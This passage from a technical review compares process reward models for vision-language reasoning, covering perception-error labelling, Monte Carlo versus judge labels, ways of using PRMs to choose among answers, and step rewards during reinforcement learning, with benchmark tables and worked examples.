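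With the two smaller models, EVPV-PRM beat VisualPRM by about one point, but it did worse on MathVision and on the vision-only version of MathVerse, where checking visual claims should have been especially useful. The two PRMs also had different training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the premise check.

EVPV is fairly cheap for best-of-N because it extracts the facts once per question and reuses them for every step and candidate.

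### Labelling perception errors

Ong and colleagues instead trained their PRMs to judge perception steps directly. GPT-4.1 wrote solutions that described the image before reasoning about it, and o4-mini checked the steps in order, stopping at the first error. The dataset has about 290,000 solutions and 1.32 million steps. About 86% of the 224,315 wrong steps were perception errors.

This percentage covers only the first error in each solution. The description always came before the reasoning, so a solution that misread the image and later made a calculation error counts only as a perception error. The share of all errors that are perceptual could therefore be much lower.

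RAVEN puzzles, in which the solver picks the missing tile of a 3 × 3 pattern from eight options, account for 88% of the wrong steps. Even without these puzzles, about 83% of the wrong steps are perceptual errors. That share ranges from 59% on everyday photographs to 96% on simple arithmetic with pictures of shapes.

Ong and colleagues also computed Monte Carlo labels from 16 continuations per step. These agreed with o4-mini's labels on only about 20% of incorrect samples. They agreed on 83% of the solutions that o4-mini labeled flawless, and the researchers discarded the rest.

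Guessing could explain part of the disagreement. If the model misreads a puzzle and then chooses at random among eight tiles, at least one of 16 continuations will pick the right tile 88% of the time. A rule that accepts a step when any continuation succeeds would then usually label the misreading correct.

Requiring success rates above 0.5 or 0.9 for Monte Carlo labels should exclude most lucky guesses, but PRMs trained on o4-mini's labels still did better overall. As the judge, o4-mini can compare a description directly with the image. With Monte Carlo labels, a continuation of the bar chart trace might include a second, correct reading of Tuesday's bar, which would make step 2 seem sound.

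### What happens without perception labels

To test perception separately, Ong and colleagues took 1,000 correct image descriptions from PuzzleVQA, a set of visual puzzles, and had GPT-4.1 make a wrong version of each by changing one small detail. The PRMs had to label all 2,000 descriptions.

| PRM | F1 with perception labels | F1 without them |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-PRM-3B | 66.8 | 33.3 |
| Qwen-VL-PRM-7B | 70.3 | 33.3 |

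On a test with equal numbers of right and wrong descriptions, a judge that approves everything gets an F1 of 66.7 on the right ones and 0 on the wrong ones, for a macro-F1 of 33.3. Both PRMs trained without perception labels therefore behaved like such a judge. They did worse than the original Qwen models, which scored 46.8 and 56.3 with no PRM training. Training a PRM only on reasoning can apparently make it more likely to approve wrong descriptions of an image.

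The labels also helped choose the best of eight answers. Removing them lowered average accuracy by 2.3 to 3.1 points when 7- and 12-billion-parameter models wrote the solutions, but by only 0.5 to 1.6 points for 27- and 32-billion-parameter models. Ong and colleagues suggest that the larger models perceive images better, so there are fewer perception errors to catch.

Leaving out perception errors also removes most of the examples of wrong steps, which could explain some of the decline. The smaller amount of data is unlikely to explain all of it, though. A balanced version of the dataset left out about 159,000 flawed solutions, mostly to RAVEN puzzles, and PRMs trained on it chose answers about as well as those trained on the full set.

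The 7-billion-parameter PRM raised average accuracy across five benchmarks by about 4 points for the 3- and 7-billion-parameter Qwen models, and by 8 to 9 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen and two Gemma models. The gains were largest on puzzles, which also made up most of the training data, with increases of up to 21 points on PuzzleVQA. They were smallest on MMMU, a set of college-level questions, at 1 to 3 points.

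Ong and colleagues attribute the large gains on puzzles to hidden reasoning ability that the PRM reveals in the bigger models. But majority voting revealed much the same ability without a PRM. It raised Gemma3-27B's accuracy on PuzzleVQA from 50.8% to 69.8%, compared with at most 67.6% when PRMs scored complete solutions.

### One PRM used in three ways

Ong and colleagues used the same PRMs to choose answers by three methods:

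- Greedy search: the model writes several versions of the next step, the PRM picks the best, and the model continues from there.
- Step averaging: the model writes complete solutions, the PRM scores every step, and the solution with the highest mean wins.
- Whole-solution scoring: the PRM reads each complete solution and gives a single probability that it is correct.

Scoring whole solutions makes the PRM act like an ORM, even though it was trained only on step labels. The figures below are average accuracies on four benchmarks and combine the results of the 3- and 7-billion-parameter PRMs.

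| Model that wrote the solutions | Single solution | Greedy search | Step averaging | Whole-solution scoring | Majority voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 50.2% | 51.5% | 51.8% | 54.4% | 53.5% |
| Gemma3-12B | 47.7% | 52.0% | 52.4% | 55.2% | 53.2% |
| Gemma3-27B | 51.3% | 57.9% | 57.6% | 59.6% | 59.7% |

Whole-solution scoring beat step averaging by 2 to 3 points. Greedy search had a slightly lower mean score than step averaging, although it scored higher in two of the six pairings of a PRM with a model. On these benchmarks, both step averaging and greedy search scored lower in all six pairings than majority voting, which picks the most common answer.

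The published results for whole-solution scoring appear to come from whichever training set, full or balanced, gave the higher score on each benchmark. Using the full set throughout reduces the method's average lead over step averaging from 2.5 to 2.1 points, if the step-averaging results also come from the full set. Its lead over majority voting with Qwen2.5-VL-7B then almost disappears.

Committing early hurts greedy search. Suppose a model proposes readings of 50 and 60 for Tuesday's bar, and the PRM scores them 0.71 and 0.70. Greedy search continues from 50 and never returns to 60. The other two methods keep complete solutions based on each reading, so the PRM can still choose between them at the end. With Qwen2.5-VL-7B on AlgoPuzzleVQA, a set of algorithmic puzzles, greedy search did worse than taking a single solution.

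Averaging step scores can dilute a serious error. Ong and colleagues found that this method tended to accept wrong solutions, and they suggest that the PRM had seen too few incorrect steps during training.

### Why VisualPRM's step scores beat an ORM

Wang and colleagues had reported the opposite result. With eight solutions from InternVL2.5-8B to choose from, selection by average VisualPRM step score beat selection by a trained ORM by 1.5 points and majority voting by 2.4. With 128 solutions, it beat the ORM by 4.3 points and majority voting by 3.1. The ORM's selections were worse with 128 solutions than with 64.

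They trained the ORM on nearly the same data, but joined the steps of each solution and gave the whole solution one label. The PRM therefore had about five times as many labels to learn from. Ong and colleagues scored whole solutions with a model trained on more than a million step labels. They were comparing ways of using a model already trained on steps, while the other study compared two ways of training a model. Step labels could be better for training while whole-solution scores are better for choosing an answer.

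Ong and colleagues also tested VisualPRM with both scoring methods. In their published averages, step averaging was about a point better for three of the four models that wrote solutions, and whole-solution scoring was 0.6 points better for the fourth. But for two of those three, the averages do not match the individual benchmark scores, and recalculating them puts whole-solution scoring slightly ahead. The safest conclusion is that the methods roughly tied for VisualPRM, so whole-solution scoring does not always have an advantage on image problems.

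Averaging may have worked better for VisualPRM because its training data included labels for steps after the first error. In the bar chart trace, if no continuation corrects the reading of 50, the Monte Carlo labels are right for step 1 and wrong for steps 2 to 5. A PRM trained on all five labels learns to keep its scores low after a misreading, which lowers the trace's mean score. Ong and colleagues discarded every step after the first error, so their PRMs had no training examples like steps 3 to 5 and may have scored such steps highly because each looks valid by itself.

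A shortage of incorrect steps is a less convincing explanation. Only about 10% of the steps in VisualPRM's training data were wrong, compared with 17% in Ong and colleagues' data, yet averaging worked better for VisualPRM.

### Choosing answers in 2026

More recent results also show only small gains from step scores over majority voting. Qiao and colleagues compared the two on four image benchmarks, choosing among 16 solutions and averaging the step scores. On solutions generated by InternVL3-8B, voting reached 54.3%, an ordinary PRM 55.0% and BayesianPRM 56.5%. On those from Qwen3-VL-8B, the figures were 52.2%, 52.2% and 53.1%. The study did not include an ORM.

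*VisConf* (Usman, Ayub and colleagues, October 2026) scores whole solutions without judging any steps. It multiplies a measure of how much the model attended to the image by a measure of the model's confidence, so a solution scores well only if both are high. It then ranks the solutions to each question and gives higher-ranked ones more weight in a vote. This consistently outperformed strong best-of-N baselines on three benchmarks with three models. But a model can attend closely to the right part of an image and still misread it, for example by reading Tuesday's bar as 50.

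### Rewarding steps during training

Step rewards alone worked best in *ProcessThinker* (June 2026), which trained versions of Qwen3-VL-8B on video questions with step rewards, outcome rewards or a mixture of the two. It estimated each step's value from four continuations. The version trained only on step rewards averaged 59.7% on four benchmarks, compared with 56.3% for the original model, and gained most on mathematics questions about videos. Part of the gain over the original model may come from the supervised training that all the versions received first.

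The method samples four responses per question and scores at most six steps in each, so training can take up to 96 extra continuations per question. Li, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *StructReward*, avoid this cost by comparing the result of each step with results from a reference solution. Their reward is

0.10 × format + 0.25 × answer + 0.75 × answer × steps × (1 + 0.15 × consistency).

"Steps" is the share of steps whose results match the reference. The other terms are each 1 or 0, depending on whether the output has the required format, the answer is correct, and the answer agrees with the last step. A trace with a wrong answer scores at most 0.10, however many steps match. A correct answer in the right format scores 0.35 if no step matches and about 1.21 if everything matches.

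The bar chart trace would therefore earn no credit for its correct reading of Monday's bar or its valid arithmetic. This prevents a model from making up for a wrong answer with partly correct steps, but step scores then can't help when every attempt fails. The method can also penalise a valid solution that takes a different route from the reference. Li and colleagues report an average gain of 4 points over the original Qwen3-VL models, but that comparison does not show how much of the gain came from adding the step term to an ordinary answer reward.

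Neither method separates misreadings of the image from bad reasoning. *Improving Vision-language Models with Perception-centric Process Reward Models* (2026) separates them by training a PRM to check a trace's statements about the image and using its step-by-step feedback during reinforcement learning. On the bar chart trace, such a reward could penalise the reading of 50 without penalising the subtraction that follows.
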